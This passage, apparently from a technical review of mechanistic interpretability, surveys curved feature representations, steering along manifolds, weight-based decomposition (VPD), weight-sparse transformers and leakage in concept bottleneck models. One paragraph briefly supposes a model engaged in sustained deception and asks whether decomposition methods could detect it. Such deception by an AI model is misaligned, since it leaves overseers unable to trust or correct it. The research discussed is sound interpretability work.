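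They also found the opposite error, in which one three-dimensional block absorbed up to three unrelated straight features. Mixing blocks of different sizes should have prevented this, but none of their attempts to train such a mixture worked. We therefore can't conclude that a feature is multi-dimensional because a block captured it, or that it is a direction because a latent did.

### Steering along a curve

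Ordinary steering adds the same vector wherever the activation starts. On a circle, the right vector depends on the starting point: moving from August to September means adding (0.5, −0.13), while moving from December to January means adding (−0.13, 0.5). *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which steers text-to-image models, gives a general formula. Let γ(*z*) be the point at position *z* on a learned curve. To move an activation from position *z* by an amount α, one adds

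γ(*z* + α) − γ(*z*).

If the curve is a straight line, γ(*z*) = *c* + *zw*, the difference is always α*w*, which is ordinary steering.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of steering along a curve in Llama 3.1 8B. They used questions whose answers were weekdays, months, letters or ages, averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activation from one answer to another, either along the curve or in a straight line.

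When they steered along the curve, probability moved through neighbouring answers in order, but along the straight line it often jumped between distant answers, which they call "teleportation". They also fitted a curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities and measured how far the steered outputs strayed from it over the whole path.

| Answers | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
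| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The curved path stayed closer by a factor of 2.8 on average. Both paths begin and end at the same activations, so the curve improves only the points in between. It therefore helps when changing Tuesday to Friday gradually, but not when only the end result matters.

Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, choosing a path along the curve of ordinary outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the path of activations they found matched the activation curve with an *R*² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line.

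*Curveball Steering* (2026) reports a few cases where its curved steering method does worse than a straight one, including steering towards corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. The method of Wurgaft and colleagues needs labelled answers to fit its curve. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) tries to remove this requirement by learning the manifold from unlabelled data.

### Circles inherited from text

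*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains how a circle can appear in a model's activations even if the model has no use for it. In ordinary text, how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. In a table of these frequencies for all pairs of months, adjusted for how common each month is, every row is roughly the previous row shifted by one place.

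The basic patterns (eigenvectors) of such a table are sine and cosine waves. Simple word-embedding models, such as word2vec, build their vectors from the strongest of these patterns. The strongest waves are the slowest, with one cycle per year. A month's two main coordinates are therefore a cosine and a sine, which place the months on a circle. Faster waves add smaller ripples in other dimensions. Karkada and colleagues proved this for word-embedding models and found that the predicted shapes closely matched those in large language models.

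The circle remained even when they removed every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics, because seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" still tie each month to its time of year. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and derives the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement of musical keys, from statistics about chords.

Months can form a circle even without a neural network. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* recorded which passages of Wikipedia contained which months, and the months formed a circle when plotted along the two axes of greatest variation. The same work trained small networks to compress twelve features with circular correlations. The circle appeared when the networks had very few dimensions and disappeared once each feature could have its own perpendicular direction. A word-embedding model can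 contain such a circle but has no later layer that could use it, so the shape alone cannot show that a feature is native.

### Whether later layers use the curve

GPT-2 has circles for weekdays and months, but in tests by Engels and colleagues it correctly answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions, about what guessing would get. Llama-3.1-8B can do calendar arithmetic, but Feucht and colleagues showed that its addition step bypasses the month circle and uses base-10 sums.

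Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the smooth steering results, which seem to support the opposite conclusion, depend on which layer is steered. Layer 28 of Llama's 32 layers is so close to the output that its activations translate almost directly into next-token scores. When the researchers moved the weekday activation around the circle at layer 2, the output changed little near each day and switched rapidly in between. Small disturbances also had the least effect near the seven days, and these low-sensitivity regions extended outwards from the centre like spokes.

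Gupta and colleagues then checked whether the model stores anything between the days. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta and colleagues confirmed the shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation due to the hour (99.8 percent) lay outside the plane of the weekdays.

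A steering test gave the clearest result. On prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along the part of the early–late difference that lies outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

When a sentence left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation still mostly stayed near one day's spoke, and it moved towards the centre as the odds became more even. If the model simply averaged the two days' vectors, the activation would lie between the spokes. In ordinary web text, the activations also formed seven clusters after Gupta and colleagues subtracted the shift that each context gave to all seven days.

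If the days are seven separate points, the strict definition that started this line of work counts the feature as reducible, because a line through any two of the points contains two sevenths of the data. The plane may still be native, since later layers read the day from it. The experiments provide little evidence that those layers use the arcs between the days.

The evidence on sensitivity is weaker than the rest. Part of the seven-fold pattern comes from the scores of the weekday words themselves, and researchers do not yet know how reliably low sensitivity identifies the activations a model normally produces. Weekdays are also an unusually hard case for a continuous curve, because there are only seven of them.

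Networks may represent truly continuous quantities with curves instead of directions. Karkada and colleagues cite work by Gurnee and colleagues (2025) in which a language model uses curved representations to decide where to break lines. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley, and found that its activations for the car's position lay along a curve. They computed the network's "beliefs" about the position from distances between activations, so their method partly produced the close match between those beliefs and the curve. The predicted frames are better evidence. Moving the activations along the curve made the car climb the hill smoothly, while moving them in a straight line between the same two positions produced a blurred car that then jumped to its destination.

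## Finding features from the weights

SAE latents, blocks and fitted curves all come from activations, so researchers have to check afterwards whether later layers use them. In January 2025, a post from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that deriving features from activations may be fundamentally flawed. It distinguishes features of the activations, which give the shortest description of the activations at one layer, from features of the model, which give the simplest account of the whole computation. In a graph with a line from each feature to every later feature it influences, the features of the model would be those that gave the fewest lines and the most clearly separate modules.

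An SAE looks for features of the activations. Native features are much closer to features of the model, because both depend on what later operations do. Features of the activations can differ from features of the model because activations contain structure that the network never uses, and because some structure in the computation isn't visible in the activations of any one layer.

### A curve in the data that the network ignores

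Apollo Research's example of unused structure is a network with two inputs that always lie on a complicated curve, although the network treats them as unrelated. For a simple version, let the inputs be *x* and *y*, let *y* equal *x*² in all the data, and let the network output *x* + *y*. The position along the curve is a single number that completely describes each input point, such as (1, 1), (2, 4) or (3, 9), and a large SAE could give every short stretch of the curve its own latent. But the network only adds its inputs, so it outputs 5 for (2, 3), which is not on the curve. Someone who believed that the network computed with the position along the curve could not predict that output.

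Real data contain far more relationships than a network of limited size can learn to use, so fully understanding a network's activations may be harder than understanding the network. The features found from activations also depend on which texts the researcher runs through the model. Apollo Research found that SAEs trained on the same model with different datasets learn very different features.

Even when later layers use a curve, an SAE may divide it in the wrong places. In another of the post's examples, a curve winds through ten dimensions, and an SAE with 500 latents covers it with 500 short segments. The later layers read 100 directions, which follow most of the curve more coarsely than the SAE does but may follow a few crucial stretches much more finely, and nothing in the activations shows which stretches those are.

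### Ten neurons that compute a square

The post's other main example is a layer of ten ReLU neurons that approximates *x*². We can build one by hand. Let five neurons compute ReLU(*x*), ReLU(*x* − 1) and so on up to ReLU(*x* − 4), and let the other five do the same with −*x* in place of *x*. Give each group the outgoing weights 1, 2, 2, 2 and 2. When *x* is 3, the first five neurons have the values 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the others are all zero. The output is

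1 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 9.

This layer gives exactly *x*² for every whole number from −5 to 5, and is at most 0.25 too high in between. Its activation has ten entries, but the output depends on only one direction, (1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2). Changing the activation in any direction at right angles to this one does not change the output.

The activations don't reveal this direction, because the same ten neurons could serve other purposes:

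| Weights on the *x* neurons | Weights on the −*x* neurons | Output for 3 | Output for −2 | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 2 | absolute value |
| 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 9 | 4 | square |
| 1, 6, 12, 18, 24 | −1, −6, −12, −18, −24 | 27 | −8 | cube |

All three networks have identical activations on every input. No method that sees only activations can tell which of them computes the square.

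Apollo Research suggested that this would be an easy experiment, and readers tried it on small trained networks. One reader used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. The second component came fairly close to *x*², but the reader agreed that it was not a helpful interpretation of the network. Another reader also found two dominant components and explained that, if the neurons added no constants, the activations for positive *x* would all be multiples of one vector and those for negative *x* multiples of another. Those two vectors span a plane whatever the outgoing weights are, so finding the plane gives no information about the function.

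The second reader then applied the same analysis to gradients, which measure how much a small change in each neuron would change the output or the loss. This recovered the right direction because a gradient depends on what happens after the activation. Here the output is a weighted sum of the neurons, so the gradient is always a multiple of the outgoing weights.

With a single output, one could look at the outgoing weights, so the post also describes a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions and writes the results to a residual stream with 10,000 entries. Each function uses ten neurons, so each neuron takes part in 20 functions on average. Each function has one direction that matters, which lies in the space of its ten neurons, and these spaces overlap. Apollo Research expects an SAE on this layer to find latents that look meaningful, because each would respond to some recognisable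 task, but expects almost none of them to match a direction that matters. The post includes no experiment to confirm this.

### Useful descriptions at several levels

One reader objected that several of these examples show the right concepts broken down differently, and that it can be useful to study a computation at more than one level. If an SAE learns "red square" and "red circle" when later layers read only "red", an analyst can still add the effects of the two latents to get the effect of "red".

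One of the post's authors replied that the same defence would work for the raw entries of the activation, since they describe the activation with no error and every feature is some combination of them. The purpose of a decomposition is to find which combinations the network uses, and if that requires information about later layers, the activations were not enough. The reader answered that people can at least use SAE latents, unlike raw entries, to see which concepts are present.

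Both points are fair, but they concern different goals. Knowing which concepts are present may be enough for monitoring the network, but not for editing it. Even those who made the argument against studying activations did not regard it as decisive.

### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

A further problem arises if different parts of a network read the same activation in different ways. Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher who helped develop the weight-based methods described below, illustrates this with a hypothetical language model that represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional part of its activations. The same 50 dimensions hold 50 attributes, such as size, furriness and tail length.

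In this example, each attribute has its own axis and each animal is a vector of length one. The squares of an animal's 50 coefficients therefore add up to 1, so a typical coefficient has a magnitude of about 0.14. The elephant's coefficient for size might be 0.3. When a text mentions an elephant, the activation in this part of the space is the elephant vector.

Some circuits (groups of weights that together do one job) look up facts about particular animals. On text about an elephant, the elephant circuit projects the activation onto the elephant direction and gets 1. The parrot circuit would typically get a value with a magnitude of about 0.14, which a threshold can remove. Other circuits use attributes. One might use an animal's furriness to predict that it will trigger allergies. Another reads the size direction, which the model also uses for houses and economies, and gets 0.3 on the elephant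 text.

Each of these 1,050 features has a single value, and a projection recovers it. But the activation is not the sum of all 1,050 features multiplied by their values. The elephant entry alone already gives the whole activation, and so do the 50 attributes together, so using both would make the reconstruction twice as long as it should be. Halving every value would fix the length, but then the dictionary's value for elephant would be 0.5 when the circuit reads 1. The choice of dictionary determines how the circuits look in a diagram:

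| Dictionary | Inputs to the elephant circuit | Inputs to the size circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 1 line, from "elephant" | up to 1,000 lines, one from each animal |
| Attributes | 50 lines, one from each attribute | 1 line, from "size" |
| Both, at half their values | half from "elephant", half through 50 lines | half from "size", half through up to 1,000 lines |

An SAE would favour the animals, because one active latent is sparser than 50. The elephant circuit would then look simple, while the size circuit would look very complicated even though it reads a single direction. Bushnaq concludes that the features a model uses need not form any one dictionary of its activations. The example also shows that features that projections can recover need not add up to the activation, although researchers often assume they do.

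Some readers replied that the attributes are the only real base units, and that "elephant" is just a name for attributes that tend to occur together. The model has no label for an elephant apart from its attributes, so it could not distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with exactly the same ones. Bushnaq agrees that there is no separate label, but answers that the model still has circuits that depend specifically on the elephant direction. A description using only attributes would hide these circuits among many tangled connections, and descriptions in terms of single neurons often fail for the same reason. The model can also represent a tiny elephant by adding the "tiny" vector to the elephant vector.

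The answer is convincing, at least under the definition of a native feature. The cat direction in the happy-cat example was also a mixture of two axes, yet it was native because a neuron read it. Bushnaq expects the same problem even when animals are more than combinations of attributes, as in a variant with 100 dimensions, 50 for attributes and 50 in which each animal has its own random vector.

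Another reader raised the case of a model that learns, through further training, how many points each animal's name is worth in Scrabble. New circuits might respond to the old elephant vector plus a Scrabble component, while older circuits still responded to the old vector. "Elephant" would then refer to two slightly different directions. Bushnaq thinks a good tool should show both instead of merging them.

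No one has shown that a real language model is organised like this. Bushnaq suspects that this organisation is common, because a model contains many circuits and there is little reason for them all to use the same set of directions. If so, it would be better to find the circuits first and then see which directions they read.

### Transcoders and crosscoders

Some methods keep the sparse dictionary but capture more of the network's computation. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, using a few active latents from a large dictionary. Each latent has one vector that reads from the residual stream and another that writes to it. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads at one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for the activations of several layers.

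These methods help, but they don't remove the basic problem. One reader of the Apollo Research post imagined an MLP that only rotates a two-dimensional space in which the data lie on a curve. A crosscoder would still cut the curve into pieces, and a transcoder would learn to map each piece to its rotated version. The authors agreed that the standard versions have much the same weaknesses as SAEs.

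A transcoder also has many more units than the MLP it replaces, and often a different nonlinear function, so it can produce the right outputs by a method the MLP could not use.

### Splitting the weights into simple pieces

Parameter decomposition splits up a network's weights rather than its activations. Goodfire explains that activations are the inputs and outputs of a model's computations, and reading them does not immediately explain the computations. The most developed version is adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied it to a small language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026).

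VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent has a reading vector V and a writing vector U. When it receives an activation *x*, it projects *x* onto V and adds that multiple of U to the output, so that

W*x* ≈ (V₁·*x*)U₁ + (V₂·*x*)U₂ + (V₃·*x*)U₃ + …

In the ten-neuron layer, the outgoing matrix has only one row, so it is already a single subcomponent, and its reading vector is the direction that matters. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition. The subcomponents must add up to the weights, but their reading vectors, unlike the latents of an SAE, don't have to add up to the activation. One subcomponent could therefore read "elephant" and another "size" from the same activation without counting anything twice.

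There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as such a sum. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore look for one that meets four requirements:

- It is parameter-faithful, meaning that the pieces add up to the original weights. An extra piece holds any remainder, and training keeps it small.
- It is minimal, meaning that the network needs as few pieces as possible on any one input.
- It is mechanistically faithful, meaning that the needed pieces give the right output whether the others are on, off or partly on.
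- It is simple, meaning that each piece contains as little machinery as possible.

The rank-one form provides some of the simplicity, but one rank-one matrix can still combine parts of two unrelated mechanisms. Training therefore includes a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens at which a subcomponent is needed. For a subcomponent needed at 500 tokens in a batch, the penalty is proportional to 500 × log₂ 501, or about 4,480. Two subcomponents needed at 250 tokens each would have a combined value of about 3,990, so the penalty favors splitting the original subcomponent.

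In principle, a complete mechanism can span several matrices, and Bushnaq and colleagues have a way to group subcomponents that work together. They rarely needed it, because most subcomponents made sense individually.

### Testing the pieces with an adversary

To find out which subcomponents an input needs, VPD trains a second network to give each one an importance *g* between 0 and 1 at every token. An importance of 1 means that the subcomponent must stay on, and 0 means that removing any fraction of it should make no difference. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by

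*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*,

where *r* can be any number from 0 to 1. If *g* is 1, then *m* is always 1. If *g* is 0, then *m* equals *r*, and the subcomponent may be off, on or anywhere in between. The altered model should still make nearly the same predictions as the original.

VPD chooses some values of *r* at random, and an adversary adjusts the others step by step to make the predictions as wrong as possible. The adversary can change only what the importance values mark as unneeded, so if it makes the predictions worse, the decomposition contains a mistake.

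A useless decomposition can pass a test that switches off all the unneeded pieces together. For example, one could invent a separate piece for every input, designed to give the correct output for that input on its own, and add one final piece to make the total equal the original weights. Each input's piece would work perfectly with everything else off, but the collection would be only a lookup table. It fails the stricter test, in which the pieces for other inputs are also partly on. That test also catches two pieces that cancel each other out, which can be removed together but not separately.

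An example from the language model shows how much the adversary matters. The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents behind this prediction without an adversary, they found six, which formed one pathway that carried gender information from "princess" and another that responded to the verb. With only those six on, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, but it fell below 0.0005 when the adversary could partly switch on the others. A search with an adversary kept 150 subcomponents, which still gave "her" a probability of only 0.443 in the worst case the adversary found. The six subcomponents could produce the word but left out most of the computation that normally leads to it, including whatever suppresses competing predictions.

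### A language model in about 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, which they trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million of the parameters, but not its token vectors. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available to the method, 9,972 remained in use after training, and an average of 205 were needed at each token.

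The table shows how well the model predicts text with different subcomponents turned on. The last column gives the share of training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed ones, plus random fractions of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed ones only | 2.94 | 12% |

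A model that uses only the needed subcomponents therefore performs as well as the original did after about an eighth of its training. This is a substantial loss, but it comes from replacing every decomposed matrix at once, while the figures for SAEs are usually for a single layer.

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs. When they trained the transcoders in the usual way, to imitate each layer's output, VPD gave a lower loss for the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when they trained the transcoders, like VPD, to preserve the model's final predictions. The next table shows how much the loss rose in that comparison, first under the training conditions and then under different ones.

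| Replacement for the MLPs | Same conditions | Different conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on the original model's activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations already altered by earlier transcoders | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Transcoders trained with one layer replaced at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

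A transcoder that copied its MLP should do about equally well in every column. The large increases suggest that transcoders trained together learn to compensate for one another's errors. VPD is less accurate in the best case but much more consistent, and this consistency is better evidence that its pieces take part in the original computation.

VPD also avoided splitting features into ever finer pieces. When Bushnaq and colleagues made eight times as many subcomponents available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, the number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

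### Attention spread over several heads

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time. For example, many models have a "previous-token head" that mostly attends to the token just before the current one. Parameter decomposition can find mechanisms that several heads share, because a subcomponent of a query or key matrix can write to all the heads in its layer.

Within one head, the attention score between a token with activation *x* and an earlier token with activation *y* is a sum over pairs of subcomponents, one for the query and one for the key. Leaving out rotary position embedding, each pair contributes

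(V_q·*x*)(U_q·U_k)(V_k·*y*).

A pair of query and key subcomponents matters in an attention head only if the query subcomponent responds to the current token, the key subcomponent responds to the earlier token, and the vectors they write match in that head.

The model's second layer has a clear previous-token head, but most of its other heads also attend to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one pair of subcomponents, both of which are necessary at more than 96 percent of tokens. Removing the pair's query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent had no clear effect on that attention. The heads seem to share a rule for where to attend but copy largely different information, although the evidence about what they copy is weak.

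Another query subcomponent in the same layer responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". Its value is high for most of these verbs, so a probe could read it from almost any sentence that contains one. But it affects the output mainly when "it", "there" or "here" comes earlier, as in "there is". The weights explain this dependence, since they show that the query subcomponent works with two key subcomponents that respond to those words.

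### Editing the model by hand

If a subcomponent is a real part of the mechanism, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found several subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley face, but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They replaced the writing vector of one of these subcomponents with a vector that strongly raises the score of the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

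Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a model's weights. A LoRA trained on ten examples disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit did, but it disturbed the model's behaviour elsewhere more. With 947 examples, LoRA was better on both measures. They also say they picked this task because the model had subcomponents that dealt almost exclusively with emoticons. The edit is good evidence about that one subcomponent, but it does not show that VPD is generally a better way to change a model.

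*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a small hackathon project, fine-tuned the same model through its subcomponents. Results improved when the author switched to training just the subcomponent whose description mentioned only German. This is one informal case, but it suggests the same conclusion.

### Scale, and mechanisms that are always on

A model with 67 million parameters is tiny by current standards, yet decomposing it took a lot of computation. The network that predicts importance has eight layers and, judging by its published dimensions, more than 500 million weights, about eight times as many as the model. When the researchers announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* in May 2026, they wrote that the approach was more or less ready for models that people care about.

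Vigouroux and Sharkey's *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* describes scaling up as expensive and risky because of the computing power it needs. It proposes decomposing only what a model uses on chosen inputs and leaving everything else in one large component. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) presents another version designed to scale, which links the pieces of the weights to the structure of the activations.

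The method may also have trouble with mechanisms that are always active, because it separates pieces partly by using differences in which pieces each input requires. A reader worried that this would exclude the mechanisms that matter most for safety, such as those behind sustained deception, which might be active on a large share of tokens. In the discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of its authors accepted that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them at every token, but expected the task to become much more manageable once the circuits were not all active at every token.

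### Whether the pieces are the network's own

VPD's subcomponents have one clear advantage over SAE latents as candidates for native features. Each reading vector belongs to a part of the network's own weights, and the adversarial test checks whether that part affects the output. But the network computes only the total, W*x*, and never computes a subcomponent's reading as a separate number, so the division into subcomponents is still the researchers' proposal.

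The adversarial test only partly supports the proposal. The KL divergence between the original and altered predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of the adversary's search, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces can therefore completely change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness, but they argue that a network with superposition can't be expected to be perfectly robust. Suppose 10,000 unused circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 of random noise. The noise typically adds up to about 1 in either direction, but an adversary that removed all the negative contributions would leave a total of about 50. To limit this effect, the adversary must use the same settings for all the texts in a batch. No one yet knows how robust a good decomposition should be.

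Minimality can also favour the wrong pieces, much as sparsity does in an SAE. Take the network that sorts post, and let *x* be 1 for foreign items and −1 for domestic ones, and *y* be 1 for parcels and −1 for letters. Suppose that some of the next layer's neurons read only *x* and others read only *y*, so that the matrix computes *x*A + *y*B for two writing vectors A and B. The same matrix also computes

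(*x* + *y*)(A + B)/2 + (*x* − *y*)(A − B)/2.

The division into *x* and *y* needs two subcomponents for every item. The division into *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* needs only one, because *x* − *y* is zero for foreign parcels and domestic letters, and *x* + *y* is zero for the other two kinds. The unneeded subcomponent contributes nothing, so no adversary can make its removal affect the output. This second division therefore meets all four requirements and does better on minimality, even though it does not match the neurons. One of its subcomponents would respond positively to foreign parcels and negatively to domestic letters. Bushnaq and colleagues found some subcomponents with two apparently unrelated roles, one for positive readings and one for negative readings, but they explain this differently.

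Subcomponents also differ between training runs. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart from another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.52 for reading vectors and 0.48 for writing vectors, compared with about 0.13 before training. For the complete rank-one matrices it was 0.28. Single-layer transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81, though those trained to preserve the final predictions scored 0.44. If dependence on random starting weights counts against SAE latents, it also counts against subcomponents.

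Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how seriously to take this result. They suggest that a network may have no single true set of mechanisms, and that many different decompositions could be equally faithful to what it computes.

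## Building networks whose format is known in advance

The methods described so far are used to work out the format of a network that has already been trained. Developers can instead fix part of the format before training by restricting the form the network's features can take. Some restrictions set only the form, such as how many connections a neuron may have, and researchers must still find out what each part represents. Others also assign content, by reserving a unit for a named concept. In both cases, training may satisfy the restriction in a way nobody intended, so researchers still need to check what the network's later operations use.

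### Sparser activations and discrete codes

Earlier work restricted activations. MLP neurons are natural units for storing features because each applies its own nonlinear function, but an ordinary network can still spread a feature over many of them. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues tried to discourage this with the softmax linear unit (SoLU). It multiplies each neuron's weighted sum by a share computed from all the sums in the layer, using the same softmax function as attention. In a layer of four neurons, a feature stored on one neuron as (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so it keeps most of its size. A feature of the same size spread over all four as (2, 2, 2, 2) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter of its original size.

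People could interpret more of the neurons in these models at a glance. But the models performed as well as ordinary ones only after the researchers added a normalisation step. That step can enlarge the small values again, so some spread-out features may have remained.

Discrete codes restrict a network more severely. In 2023, Alex Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned language models with up to 410 million parameters to use such codes in some components. Each of these components compares its activation with a large list of learned vectors, called codes, and passes on only the sum of the few most similar. Performance fell modestly, and switching on codes associated with a topic moved the generated text towards that topic.

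An SAE describes a network's activations, but the network still runs on the original activations. With codes, later layers receive only the chosen codes from the component, so any information they use from it must be in the choice of codes. The codes still have no meanings assigned in advance, and a single code can stand for a combination such as "blue square" even if the network could have used colour and shape separately.

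### Setting most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the connections instead. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after each training step they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They tightened the limit gradually until, in the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also kept only about one in four activations nonzero.

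Rotating the residual stream of such a model would not change its output, but it would make its zero weights nonzero. The restriction therefore makes individual entries of the stream matter in a way they don't in an ordinary transformer. A neuron that can read only a few entries cannot read a concept spread across hundreds of them, so training favors storing each concept in one or a few entries.

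To see whether this worked, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it while the rest of the network was fixed at its average values. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models (models without the restriction) with the same pretraining loss. Disabling only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

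The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has nine connections. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening mark: one is positive for either kind, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as a key to find the opening mark, and the second's as a value to copy the mark's type to the end of the string. These are unusually clear native features because the weights show which operation reads each of them. They may also serve other tasks, since the circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network and this task uses only nine.

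A circuit for nested lists led to a prediction about new inputs. The model must end a list with either one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among forty tokens they give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The complete model did make this mistake. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also made it treat a flat list as nested. Dense models of similar ability failed on long lists too, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that they use the same method.

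Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, and they have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the models interpretable. Making a model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both performance and interpretability. They closely examined three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread across several neurons that also had other functions.

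A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70M.

Gao and colleagues have also begun to use sparse models to study dense ones. They train a sparse model together with bridges, which are small maps that translate activations between the two models at every layer, so that predictions stay good when a run switches from one model to the other partway through. In one test, they changed the sparse model's activation for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into a four-layer dense model. The dense model's probability of producing a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. Each bridge is effectively an SAE whose latents are the sparse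 model's activations, so a successful translation does not by itself show that the dense model stores the feature in the same form.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model also fixes what its units represent. In the design that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, a network first predicts a list of human-chosen concepts and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. Training requires labels for both the concepts and the answers. If the units held only their concepts, the concepts would be native by construction, because the last step would have no other information to use.

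But the training objective only requires a unit to predict its concept. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that the unit can also carry other information, in the worst case the entire input. When the answer depends on more than the listed concepts, this extra information can reduce the training loss. The result is leakage, in which a unit labelled with one concept also carries other information that later layers use.

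Suppose that the network that sorts post has a single concept unit, labelled "parcel", and that the unit takes these values:

| Item | Value of the "parcel" unit |
|---|---|
| Domestic letter | 0.1 |
| Foreign letter | 0.4 |
| Domestic parcel | 0.6 |
| Foreign parcel | 0.9 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the unit identifies parcels perfectly. But its four values are all different, so the last step can use them to sort items into all four bins, even though the unit's label doesn't include destination. This leakage also spoils interventions. If someone sets the unit to 0.9 to make the network treat a domestic item as a parcel, the network will send it abroad.

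*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies people as male or female and encodes the name of a basketball team in its concept "young". Such leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't reduce accuracy and may even increase it.

One way to detect leakage is to make the concept labels meaningless. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains models after giving each training image the concept labels of another image. The labels then contain no information about the image or the answer, so a model that still answers well must be using information that the labels don't supply. A second test replaces activations with their average over training images that have the same label, and checks whether accuracy drops. LF-CBM, an existing design, leaked strongly because its last step predicted the answer from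 small differences between continuous activations. The paper's proposed design showed no sign of leakage.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage, which is how much more information a predicted concept carries about the answer than the concept's true value does. Average leakage was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck, 0.098 for one that represents each concept with a vector instead of a number, and 0.108 for a probabilistic design. *CBM-Bench* (2026) defines leakage as a share of the total uncertainty about the answer, so on that scale 0.05 means five percent per concept. These figures come from a single training run of each model. A fourth design scored 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so a low leakage score is not evidence that a network uses its concepts.

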